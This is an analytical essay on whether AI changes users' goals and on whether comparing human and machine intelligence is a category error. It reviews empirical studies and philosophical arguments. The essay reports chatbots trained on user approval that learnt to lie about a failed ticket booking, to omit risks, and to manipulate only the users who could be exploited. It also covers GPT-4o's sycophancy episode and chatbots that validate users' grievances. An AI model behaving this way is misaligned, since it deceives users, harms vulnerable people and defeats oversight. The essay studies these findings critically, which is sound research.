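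If this is right, the experiment is evidence against the instrument view's claim that users can stop using a tool and carry on as before. It would also explain how the 2020 experiments could have found nothing even if the feeds had influenced people earlier. However, no participant switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the researchers inferred the lasting effect by comparing different people. People who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from others in ways the researchers could not measure, such as how much they like to be in control. And Facebook may simply have had less political influence than X.

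Switching the algorithm on or off didn't change how people felt about the opposing party or which party they supported. The opinions that did change were attitudes and priorities, and seven weeks is too short to establish a change in values. The study also can't show that changing people's opinions made them use X more. People who switched the algorithm on used X more than those who didn't, but the posts it promoted had nearly five times as many likes on average, so they may just have been more entertaining. X's owner controls what the algorithm promotes, so any political influence may have been deliberate. In that case, the feed would be a tool that serves its owner's goals.

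### Training chatbots on approval

Developers can create a similar loop with chatbots by training them on users' ratings. The main worry is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In an early experiment, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models on the approval of users simulated by other language models.

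In one test, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and failed, but the user could not see the failure. Admitting it earned bad ratings, so the chatbot learnt to claim it had booked the ticket. In another test, undecided users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and gave better ratings later in the conversation if they went ahead. The chatbot learnt to leave out the risks. Here, as in the ten-week example, the system earned a higher score by changing what the user chose to do.

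Such behaviour could also be hard to detect. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learnt to recognise them from hints about their character and behaved normally with the others. Adding safety training, or using another model to remove bad conversations from the training data, helped in some tests but made the manipulation subtler in others. Williams and colleagues used a small, long-outdated model and designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour. The results show what this kind of training can produce, but they are weak evidence of how commercial chatbots behave now.

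On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had made the model flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI explained, as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the main reward, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

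*The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that some testers had sensed before the release that the model was slightly off. But users in trials had rated it well, and the company trusted the ratings. The complaints began once the update reached the public. People had responded well to single answers from a chatbot that many of them disliked once they got to know it. This gives some support to the view that AI is a tool, because users noticed the problem, complained, and got the old version back.

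Users could complain about the flattery because their standards had not changed. Flattery earns approval by agreeing with what someone already thinks, so the episode is evidence that ratings changed the model, but not that the model changed its users. If a chatbot slowly changed its users' standards, they might never complain, because by then they would approve of the result.

People were also asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, "as AI and society have co-evolved", according to an OpenAI statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*. That made flattery more dangerous, because someone deciding whether to leave her husband has more to lose from it than someone who wants a recipe.

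In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the update on too much attention to short-term feedback and said it "did not fully account for how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time". Clickbait has the same problem. Judging a chatbot over months would help catch flattery that people tire of, but it would also reward the chatbot for any change in its users that made them easier to please, as the ten-week score rewarded outrage. To avoid both problems, developers can't rely on approval alone, however long they measure it. They also have to decide which kinds of influence on users are acceptable.

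## What conversations with AI do to attitudes, preferences and values

To learn whether a chatbot has changed users' standards, researchers have to compare people who used it with similar people who did not, because users' approval can't show this. Such comparisons, made since 2023, show that chatbots can shift people's answers about their attitudes, preferences and values. In an experiment on values, however, the shift had mostly disappeared by the next task.

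### Opinions picked up while writing

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a writing assistant also changes what people think. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a post on a mock discussion site asking whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant that suggested a continuation whenever they paused. It ran on GPT-3, a forerunner of the models in ChatGPT. For half of these writers, a hidden prompt instructed the assistant to argue that social media is good for society, and for the other half, that it is bad.

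People whose AI writing assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good. Some of them may just have been in a hurry, since the effect was largest among those who finished fastest. But in a survey afterwards, without the assistant, 45% of them called social media good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided writers.

Researchers often express such a difference as an effect size, *d*:

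*d* = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

*d* compares the gap between the groups with how widely people's answers ordinarily vary, as measured by the standard deviation. In the survey, *d* was 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.22 standard deviations moves someone from the middle of the group to above about 59% of it. This figure does not measure how many people changed their minds, or for how long.

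Even when the assistant argued against their own view, only 30% of participants thought its suggestions were unbalanced. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that its arguments persuaded participants, because their posts favoured its view from the first sentence instead of moving towards it gradually. They suggest that some participants may have inferred their own opinions from what they had just written.

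The experiment shows that a biased assistant can change people's opinions, but it doesn't show whether an ordinary one does. Jakesch and colleagues deliberately made the bias strong and chose a topic on which few people have entrenched views. They also surveyed participants in the same session, so the results don't show whether the new opinions lasted even a day.

In March 2026 Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including Mor Naaman, a co-author of the earlier study, published a follow-up in *Science Advances* on more contested questions, such as the death penalty and whether felons should vote. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, more than 2,500 people took part, and those with a biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale. Even people who accepted none of its suggestions shifted, so people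 inferring their opinions from borrowed words can't explain the whole effect.

The interactive assistant moved attitudes more than the same suggestions did as static text, according to a summary in *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026). Reading the suggestions therefore doesn't fully explain the shift either. An argument seems to be more persuasive when people encounter it while writing their own.

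Naaman told Scientific American, for *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*, that his team had warned people about the AI's bias before or after they wrote, and "nothing helped". Warnings did help in the three experiments of *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, where people classified items with advice from a biased AI. In one of them, however, warned participants still followed the AI's mistakes while it was advising them, and copied its bias less only once they worked alone. The tasks may explain the difference. A classification is right or wrong, so a warned person can look for errors, whereas an argument against the death penalty may be sound and still be one-sided.

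Changes in attitude can last longer when a chatbot argues openly. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had a version of GPT-4 chat with about 2,200 Americans and try to talk them out of a conspiracy theory they believed. Belief fell by about 20% on average and was still that low two months later. Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment in which five-minute chats with a chatbot told to change people's moral judgements had an effect that lasted two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect.

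People can also change each other's attitudes through conversation. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla reported in 2016 that a ten-minute doorstep conversation reduced prejudice against transgender people among voters in Miami for at least three months. AI differs mainly in its reach. A canvasser talks to a few households in an evening, while one model with a slant could help millions of people write. Naaman points out in Science News that 20,000 voters in Pennsylvania could be enough to change the result of an election.

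These experiments are evidence that a tool can change its user's attitudes without her noticing, but they don't show that the biased assistants changed users' goals. The assistants were still tools, since they served the purposes of the researchers who wrote their hidden instructions.

### Whom people want to confide in

People's preferences about whom to turn to when upset affect their friendships as well as their use of software. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied these preferences in a survey and two experiments, with 1,951 participants in total. In the experiments, participants recalled a recent emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with an AI or another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them, regardless of their choice, to chat by text for five minutes with either a person or a chatbot (GPT-4o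 in one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 in the other). Both kinds of partner had instructions to be supportive and empathetic.

People rated the AI above the human listener only if they had asked for an AI. They did not seem to get better replies from the chatbots, since a language model that scored the transcripts rated the replies to people who had wanted a human as equally empathetic. Earlier studies may therefore have found AI more comforting than people largely because of participants who already preferred AI.

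After the conversation, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Shi and colleagues conclude that talking to an AI makes people more willing to choose one next time, and this held among people who had first asked for a human. But the group sizes suggest that talking to a person had the larger effect. About 68% of the people who talked to an AI had chosen AI beforehand, so the share choosing AI rose by only two or three points. About 62% of those who talked to a person had chosen AI beforehand, so the share fell by about 17 points.

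That comparison is rough, since the question before the chat mentioned a "human participant" and not a stranger. Still, a plausible reason for the fall is that participants had expected human listeners to be much more judgemental than AI, and those who talked to a human then rated people as far less judgemental than before. Those who talked to an AI found it more supportive than they had expected. Both groups were learning about their options, as Ana did when she found out what rents were in the other city, so this change of preference is compatible with the instrument view.

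The same paper reports a longer study, run with OpenAI, in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. Before and after the study, participants reported whether they would choose to talk about personal issues with AI, a human or both. Among the 981 people analyzed, the share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The changes differed by topic.

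| **Topic of the daily conversations** | **Would choose AI, before and after** | **Would choose a human, before and after** |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The people who stuck to non-personal topics also used ChatGPT daily and hardly changed, so getting used to it doesn't explain the result. People who could talk about anything moved towards AI almost as much as those with personal topics, although only about 10% of their conversations were mainly emotional support, compared with 43% in the personal group. Perhaps a few personal conversations are enough. Shi and colleagues therefore simplify slightly when they write in their summary that preferences shifted only when conversations turned personal. The shift away from humans was smaller in the group that could talk about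 anything, and not clearly different from that of the non-personal group.

The study has other weaknesses. It began with 2,539 people, and those who dropped out or skipped days may have enjoyed the chats less than those who stayed. The groups started from different levels despite random assignment, but the analysis adjusted for this. Participants also reported whom they would choose rather than whom they actually turned to when something went wrong.

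Even so, this finding is harder for the instrument view to explain than the results of the five-minute chats. Most participants presumably did not set out to rely less on other people, yet after a month some ranked their options differently. They might have become more interested in AI because they learned more about it, but it is less obvious what a month with a chatbot could have taught them about talking to humans. Their underlying goal, to feel understood, may still have been the same. If the preference lasted for years and friendships lapsed, something closer to a value could change, but a 28-day study is too short to show whether that happens.

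### A shift in values that faded

Psychologists often measure values using Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges basic values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. One half of the circle covers personal interests and contains openness to change (such as wanting independence and novelty) and self-enhancement (caring about success and power). The other half covers relations with other people and contains conservation (such as respect for tradition and security) and self-transcendence (concern for the welfare of others).

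Rahman and colleagues used this theory to test whether a chatbot can shift people's values without recommending anything. In each of three rounds, their 200 American participants read a real dilemma posted online, wrote at least 30 words of advice, and filled in a questionnaire about their own values. In one dilemma, which resembles Ana's, someone must choose between taking a better-paid job in another city and staying with a partner who likes their current city. In another, a young man is about to move out while his family needs his money and his help with a younger sibling.

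Everybody worked without AI in the first and third rounds. In the second, 150 people discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini before writing their advice, 50 with each. The chatbots had instructions to act as a "thinking partner", promote no values and leave the recommendation to the participant. Every conversation opened with the same question about what was worth weighing, so that the participant's own leaning wouldn't prompt the chatbot to agree. Each conversation lasted at least five messages and at most ten minutes. The other 50 people instead read a fixed text that an AI had combined from answers by the same three models.

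The questionnaire describes people, and participants rate from 1 to 6 how much each person is like them. The researchers used different descriptions in each round and calculated a score for personal focus:

personal focus = average rating of the 7 personal items − average rating of the 10 social items

Because the score is a difference, someone who rates everything highly does not seem more self-interested than someone who rates everything low. The researchers then estimated the effect of each chatbot by comparing changes, not levels:

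effect = change in the group that chatted − change in the group that read

In the second round, this effect was 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini. Dividing by the first-round standard deviation of 0.837, which AI could not have influenced, gives a *d* of 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37. A *d* of 0.51 would move someone from the middle of the group to above almost 70% of it, which is a large shift for a chat of a few minutes. On average, all three groups went from leaning towards social values to leaning towards personal ones.

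Most of the shift came from a rise in self-enhancement. The conversations seem to have made participants care more about success, but their ratings of their concern for others fell very little.

The comparison group rules out several explanations. Everybody advised on dilemmas and answered questions about values, so these activities alone can't account for the difference. Nor can the AI label or exposure to AI-written text, because the comparison group had both. But the groups differed in more than whether they had a conversation:

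- People who chatted spent about 12 to 14 minutes on the second round, and people who read spent about 9. Extra time to think might have produced some of the shift.
- People who chatted had to put their thoughts into words before they wrote their advice. They might have shifted just as much after writing notes or talking to a friend.
- The fixed text only restated considerations that were already in the dilemma, while a chatbot could bring up new ones.

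The experiment therefore shows that a chatbot session shifted people's answers, but not that the cause was specific to AI. Rahman and colleagues suspect that the models reflect the individualist outlook of the rich Western societies that produced them, which would explain why chatbots from three companies all shifted answers in the same direction. But people might just as plausibly think more about success because they spent longer thinking about a stranger's career. Participants reused words and ideas from their conversations in their advice, but those who reused more did not shift more. How much they liked the chatbot made no clear difference either.

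By the third round the effect had almost disappeared. Differences from the comparison group ranged from −0.06 to 0.08 points, and none was statistically significant. About a third of the decline came from the comparison group drifting towards personal focus, and the rest from the people who had chatted moving back. With 50 people in each group, a small lasting effect could have gone undetected.

If a value is a lasting standard, a shift that fades within the hour is not a change of values. Rahman and colleagues distinguish a person's enduring values from the priorities active while she makes a judgement. Temporary priorities can still have permanent results, because people often consult a chatbot just before they decide. Suppose Ana talked to one for ten minutes and accepted the job that evening. Her concern for her family might return to normal by morning, but she would have signed the contract.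 The experiment supports only the temporary shift in priorities, not the effect on a decision like Ana's. Participants were advising strangers, and the researchers did not score whether the conversations changed what they recommended.

### Flattery and regret

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The chatbot either took their side or gave more balanced answers. Those whose chatbot took their side were less willing to take steps to repair the conflict. They also trusted the chatbot more, rated its answers more highly and were more inclined to use it again, which helps to explain why training on users' approval produces sycophancy.

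The flattering chatbot mentioned the other person less often and was less likely to raise that person's point of view. This suggests how it could have had its effect without giving bad advice, since someone who hears only about her own grievances has less reason to apologise. A friend who always takes her side might do the same. The experiments compared one chatbot with another, not with friends, so they show the effect of flattery rather than of AI itself. But the same work found that chatbots endorsed what users had done about 50% more often than people did. Participants again reported the outcome themselves, and nobody checked who apologised later.

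*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million real-world conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain work. To protect users' privacy, an automated system rated the conversations for signs that they could give someone false beliefs, replace her value judgements with the chatbot's, or lead her to act against her own values. In the paper's example, a woman is deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. A chatbot could wrongly tell her that the land is scrub, pressure her into ranking jobs above wildlife, or draft a public comment that doesn't express her view.

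Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were much higher when people discussed relationships, lifestyle or health. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, and the risk was higher in those conversations. At a rate of one in a thousand, a service with ten million conversations a day would still have 10,000 severe cases daily.

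Some of these users let the chatbot make decisions that most people would make themselves. They asked what to write to a romantic partner, and it supplied complete messages, with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. Others called the chatbot "Master" and asked its permission for everyday choices. In some conversations, it agreed that the user was being persecuted, or called someone toxic or narcissistic based only on the user's account.

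Sharma and colleagues mostly measured what could have happened, because you can seldom tell from a transcript what someone did next or what she would have done without the chatbot. Someone who asks a chatbot what to text her boyfriend might otherwise have asked her sister. They did find some people who had sent a message the chatbot wrote and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". This is better evidence of harm than any rating, but it also suggests that these users had kept their own standards, since they would not have regretted the message if their values had changed to match it.

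The study was not designed to detect changes in people's values, which would be the hardest changes to reconcile with the view that AI is a tool. It examines whether people's judgements and actions fit their values, so it has to treat those values as fixed. If a year of conversations had changed someone's values, that person's choices would fit the new values, and the earlier mismatch would seem to have disappeared.

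When users left feedback, they gave more thumbs-up than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk, just as participants in the sycophancy experiments preferred the flattering answers. These conversations also became more common in this sample between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. New models came out around then, but different people may also have started to leave feedback, so Sharma and colleagues do not claim to know the cause.

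### What would show a lasting change of goals

Almost all these results depend on what people said about themselves, usually within minutes. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Long-term Measurements* that researchers need to follow people over time, because some effects may build up too slowly to show in a single conversation. They recommend measuring the same users repeatedly with established psychological scales, including Schwartz's. The controlled studies they describe lasted three to twelve weeks and mostly dealt with loneliness, dependence and relationships. Such studies lose participants, and people who know that researchers are reading their chats may behave differently.

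A convincing study would need to distinguish a new goal from a new way of reaching an old one. Suppose researchers recruited several thousand people like Ana who were thinking about their careers, and recorded what each wanted to achieve and why. For six months, a randomly chosen third would discuss their plans with a chatbot, another third with a human careers adviser, and the rest with neither. All three groups would get the same facts about jobs, pay and rents, so that a change in one group would be less likely to reflect better information. The discussions would then end, and a year later the researchers would look at what the participants had done.

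If the people who had used the chatbot now pursued different things in their jobs and in how they spent their money and holidays, that would be strong evidence that the chatbot had changed their goals and perhaps their values. Comparing them with people who had human advisers would show whether AI had an effect that ordinary advice does not. Measuring people long after they stopped using the chatbot would rule out a shift like the one Rahman and colleagues found.

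None of the studies described above comes close to this. Costello and colleagues followed people for two months, but they measured beliefs about conspiracies. Shi and colleagues found a change of preference after 28 days, but they measured it while the habit was still new and did not check again. The longest-lasting change to values that Rahman and colleagues mention came from a 2014 experiment without AI, in which a 30-minute exercise to make people care more about others still had an effect four weeks later. This suggests that researchers could detect a lasting change if chatbots caused one, and they could easily add a similar follow-up to a chatbot experiment.

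The evidence so far shows that chatbots can change their users' minds, but not that they change their users' goals. This lack of evidence is not reassuring, because hardly anyone has looked for changes in goals over more than a few weeks. Longer controlled studies may also become harder to run, since they need people who are willing to go without a chatbot for months.

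## Whether comparing human and machine intelligence is a category error

People who regard AI as an agent often say it is nearly as intelligent as human beings, or more so. Some philosophers reply that such comparisons make no sense. A category error is applying a concept to a kind of thing it can be neither true nor false of, such as calling the number two blue. If calling a machine intelligent is an error of this kind, no test result could show that a machine is more or less intelligent than a person. AI could still change what its users want.

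### Ryle's visitor

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle coined the term "category mistake". *Descartes’ myth* (Ryle, 1949) describes a foreigner whose hosts show him the colleges, libraries, playing fields and offices of Oxford or Cambridge. The visitor asks where the university is. He has already seen it, because the university is the way those places are organised, not another building. In another example, a man watching his first game of cricket sees who bowls and who bats, and asks whose role it is to supply the team spirit. Team spirit is roughly the keenness with which the players do those jobs.

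Ryle was attacking Descartes's view that the mind is a separate thing that controls the body, which he mocked as "the Ghost in the Machine". He accepted that people think, but objected to listing minds and bodies side by side, the way a shopper might list a left glove, a right glove and a pair of gloves as three purchases.

Critics of AI have borrowed Gilbert Ryle's term "category mistake", but his examples also count against some of those critics. Suppose an engineer shows a visitor a language model's parameters and the calculation that picks each token, and the visitor objects that he has seen no intelligence. If intelligence is a way of doing things, as team spirit is, the visitor was looking for the wrong type of thing. This leaves open whether the model is intelligent, but it means that listing the model's parts can't rule it out.

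Category errors are also harder to identify than Ryle's stories suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* reports that philosophers have no agreed definition and still dispute whether such sentences are meaningless. W. V. Quine dismissed the view that they are meaningless as "just a spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences". Whether a sentence sounds odd can also depend on what people assume. "The priest is pregnant" sounds absurd to someone who thinks all priests are men, but ordinary to someone who knows a female priest. Similarly, "The machine is thinking" may sound odd because of what people believe about machines.

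### Three different complaints

People who object to comparing human and machine intelligence may mean any of three things:

- The concept of intelligence cannot apply to a machine.
- The concept can apply, but there is no single scale on which to compare a machine with a person.
- The concept can apply, and the machine scores low.

A comparison is a category error only if the concept cannot apply to one of the things compared. Comparing a person's fitness with that of the number two is a category error because a number can be neither fit nor unfit. A weightlifter and a marathon runner are both fit, but nobody can say which is fitter without deciding how much strength and endurance count. Both are fitter than an office worker who gets out of breath on the stairs.

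Well-known sceptics about AI often accept the comparison with human intelligence and argue that AI falls short. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called current systems "nowhere near" human-level intelligence. Hassabis said they still needed to learn from a few examples, learn continuously, and get better at remembering, reasoning and planning. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said that language models would never reach human-level intelligence because they can't predict the consequences of actions in the physical world. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected AI to do "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two years. The three disagreed about how machines compare with people, so they all assumed that the comparison makes sense.

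If comparing human and machine intelligence is a category error, it remains one however well machines perform, whereas a complaint about low scores can become outdated as machines improve. The two objections are easy to confuse when a machine does badly at something, because "it can't reason" could then mean either.

### Words for living beings

The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker have made the most detailed case that psychological words don't apply to machines, though their main target is the way scientists write about brains. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003; second edition 2022), they object to statements that the brain thinks, decides or remembers. They call this mistake the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes, because it ascribes to a part what only the whole person can do. On their account, saying that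 a brain thinks is like saying that an aeroplane's engines fly.

A computer isn't part of a living being, so this fallacy does not cover it. Bennett and Hacker (2006), in *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle*, accept this but still think it is a mistake to ascribe psychological properties to computers. In their view, words like "think" and "know" make sense only where there is behaviour that would count as thinking or knowing. For example, a child who sees the cat run under the sofa and goes to look for it shows that she thinks the cat is there. Nothing a chair or an oyster could do would count as behaving thoughtfully, so it makes no sense to say that either thinks. They follow Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that only a living human being, or something that behaves like one, can be said to see or be blind.

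Bennett and Hacker compare a computer's memory to a filing cabinet, which stores information but remembers nothing, and its arithmetic to a slide rule, which gives people the result of a calculation but does not itself calculate. They argue that literally calculating requires grasping concepts, knowing the rules one is following and understanding the operations, and that computers "do not and cannot" do this.

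This argument has weakened since 2006 by its own standard. Bennett and Hacker accept that a little girl believes, in an attenuated sense, that her father is a doctor, because she says so and can point to where the doctor is. They deny that part of a brain can believe anything even in this sense, because it can't assert things or answer questions. But chatbots now produce assertions and answer questions, and a robot with a camera can look under a sofa. If behaviour determines whether the word "believe" makes sense, then asking whether such a system believes anything is at least sensible, even if the answer is no.

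Bennett and Hacker could reply that a chatbot's text is like the reading on a slide rule, with no understanding behind it. That may be true, but it is a claim about how chatbots work, which researchers would have to investigate because the meaning of the word "believe" can't settle it. In *The Nonsense View*, the philosopher Carrie Figdor argues that Bennett and Hacker's criticism of neuroscientists also fails by their own standards.

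*Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) argues that ascribing general intelligence or agency to a language model is a category mistake, however capable the model is, because it projects onto the machine something that exists only in human practices. When a person asserts something, others can challenge her, ask for her reasons and hold her to what she said. A model's output enters the same conversations, but on Fenoglio's account only people judge whether it is correct and answer for the consequences.

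This explains well why nobody can hold a chatbot to a promise, but it doesn't show that comparing human and machine intelligence is a category error. A crow that bends a wire to reach food can't give reasons or make commitments either, yet biologists can meaningfully compare the problem-solving of crows and apes. Fenoglio also leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems the standing they now lack. If they could, the idea of a machine having that standing makes sense, even though no machine has it now.

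### Vallor on "superhuman"

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, objects to calling AI "superhuman", which she argues in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024) means "human, but more so". Aeroplanes and cheetahs travel faster than any runner, but nobody calls them superhuman. Superman can fly and lift heavy things, as a rocket and a forklift can, but she thinks the word fits him because he also loves, grieves and doubts. She believes present AI systems have no experience at all and are therefore too unlike people to be superhuman.

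Vallor put this to Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who warns about losing control of superhuman AI, which he defines as AI that outperforms humans "on a vast array of tasks". She replied that this definition reduces a human being to a versatile machine for completing tasks. If outperforming humans on a narrower set of tasks were enough, superhuman machines would have existed since the Second World War, when the British computer Colossus broke codes faster than people could. She also asked what counts as a task. Playing with a child takes intelligence, but it has no correct solution, and a parent who looked for the most efficient way would be doing it wrong.

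Her claim about how people use the word "superhuman" isn't quite right. Go players call some programs superhuman and mean only that they play better than any person, not that they can grieve. But the word does suggest the broader meaning when it describes AI in general rather than skill at one game. She is also right that a list of tasks leaves out much of what people value in human intelligence.

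Vallor accepts that machines can be faster and more accurate than people, so her essay supports an objection to the scale more than a charge of category error. She goes further in an interview with Nautilus, saying that thinking without experience "is like water without the hydrogen". If she is right, a machine without experience can't think, however well it performs. But she also calls it conceivable that brains carry out some kind of biological computation, and she denies that present AI thinks on the grounds that it has no experience. That claim could turn out to be false, so disagreeing with her is not a category error.

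### Turing, submarines and human computers

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing called the question whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He therefore partly agreed with critics who say it makes no sense, but he proposed replacing it with an imitation game. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes.

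Machines met Turing's standard later than he expected. In a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people talked for five minutes with another person and a language model at the same time. They picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a particular kind of person. This did not settle whether machines think, and Turing's test never could, because, as the University of Vienna philosopher Durt points out, a machine could pass by simulating a person perfectly, whether or not it really thinks. The test can answer a narrower question, which is whether people can tell a machine from a person through text.

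In 1984 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that whether machines can think is "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim". He was criticising Turing for spending effort on criteria for thinking. In English, aeroplanes fly but submarines don't swim, while the ordinary Russian verb for swimming also covers what ships and submarines do. This difference between the languages has no bearing on what submarines can do. Dijkstra's point also counts against treating people's reluctance to say that machines "think" as a discovery about machines. It works less well for words that have consequences, such as "suffer", because whether a machine can suffer could matter a great deal to how people should treat it.

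People have also extended words from humans to machines before. Until the middle of the twentieth century, a computer was usually a person who did calculations for a living, and when Turing wrote in 1936 about what a computer could do, he meant someone with paper and a pencil. Some philosophers still object to saying that machines compute. Bennett and Hacker call such talk a mere manner of speaking, and the philosopher Alva Noë, in *Rage against the machine*, says that computers "don't even compute". At the other extreme, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, quoted in *Will AI Succeed?*, wrote in 1995 that computers had been thinking for 35 years.

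The philosopher Daniel Dennett defends stretching words in this way. He thinks some processes in the brain are enough like guessing or deciding to justify the same words, just as a young child can "sort of believe" her father is a doctor. Bennett and Hacker reply that a brain is then also "sort of" an ocean, since both are grey and wrinkled and have currents running through them. They are right that almost any two things are alike in some way. A stretched word also has to help explain or predict something, and "compute" clearly does, since anyone can check whether a machine has computed a sum correctly.

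Ryle himself thought that most words change their meaning somewhat from one context to another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle*, he called what follows from using a word its "implication threads". When a word is applied to a new kind of thing, some of these implications no longer hold. "The computer has plenty of memory" implies that it can store large files, but not that it can feel nostalgic. The same would be true of "intelligent". People can apply the word to a machine without a category error, but they would be wrong to assume that everything it implies about a person is also true of the machine.

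### Legg and Hutter's formula

Even if the concept applies to machines, there may be no common scale. In 2007 the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed one. They defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and expressed this as a formula:

Υ(*π*) = Σ<sub>*μ*∈*E*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> *V*<sub>*μ*</sub><sup>*π*</sup>

The symbols have these meanings:

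- *π* is the agent, which the formula treats only as a rule for choosing actions in response to what has happened so far.
- *μ* is an environment, such as a game or a maze, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V*<sub>*μ*</sub><sup>*π*</sup> is the total reward the agent can expect in environment *μ*.
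- *K*(*μ*) is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that produces the environment. A simple environment has a short program.
- 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
- Σ means that one adds up the weighted rewards over all the environments, and Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the resulting score.

The formula has no term for brains, silicon or experience, so in principle it can score a person, a crow and a chatbot on the same scale. Scoring a chatbot this way assumes that the concept of intelligence can apply to machines, so the formula would not persuade someone who denies this.

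The weighting also needs a defence. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because people generally prefer simpler hypotheses when several fit the evidence. But an environment that takes 30 more bits to describe counts for only about a billionth as much, and raising a child or running a hospital ward takes a lot of bits to describe. Someone who thinks intelligence shows mostly in complicated situations could reasonably choose other weights. Decathlon scoring involves a similar choice, since officials had to decide how many points a long jump is worth compared with a fast 100 metres.

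Even the preference for simplicity doesn't fix the weights, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. As a made-up example, take one agent that is good at a pattern game and another that is good at a maze, and suppose these are the only environments. In one language, the shortest program for the pattern game has 1 bit and the one for the maze has 3. In another, the lengths are the other way round. (Real programs would be much longer.)

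| | **Reward in pattern game** | **Reward in maze** | **Score if the pattern game is simpler** | **Score if the maze is simpler** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent A** | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| **Agent B** | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.50 |

In the first language, agent A's score is 0.9 × ½ + 0.2 × ⅛, or about 0.48, and A ranks as more intelligent. In the second, B does, although neither agent has changed. For any two general-purpose languages, switching from one to the other can add only a limited number of bits to a program, but even ten bits change a weight by a factor of 1,024.

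In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter himself proved that this problem is serious. A suitably contrived language can put an agent with a foolish rule close to the top of the scale, so they concluded that the measure is entirely subjective. One could insist on a natural, simple language, but nobody has shown which one is right. There is also no general method for calculating *K*, so nobody can work out any person's or machine's exact score. The formula is still a clear definition of one kind of intelligence. It also shows that a common scale requires choices about what counts, and that the mathematics doesn't determine those choices.

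### Measuring tasks in human time

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a more practical scale. It measures the difficulty of a task by how long skilled people take to do it. METR then has a model attempt many tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve of roughly this form to the results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)<sup>*β*</sup>)

Here *t* is the time people need for a task, and *β* determines how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, *h*, is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a horizon of four hours and a *β* of 1 would succeed at 80% of the tasks that take people one hour and 20% of those that take 16 hours.

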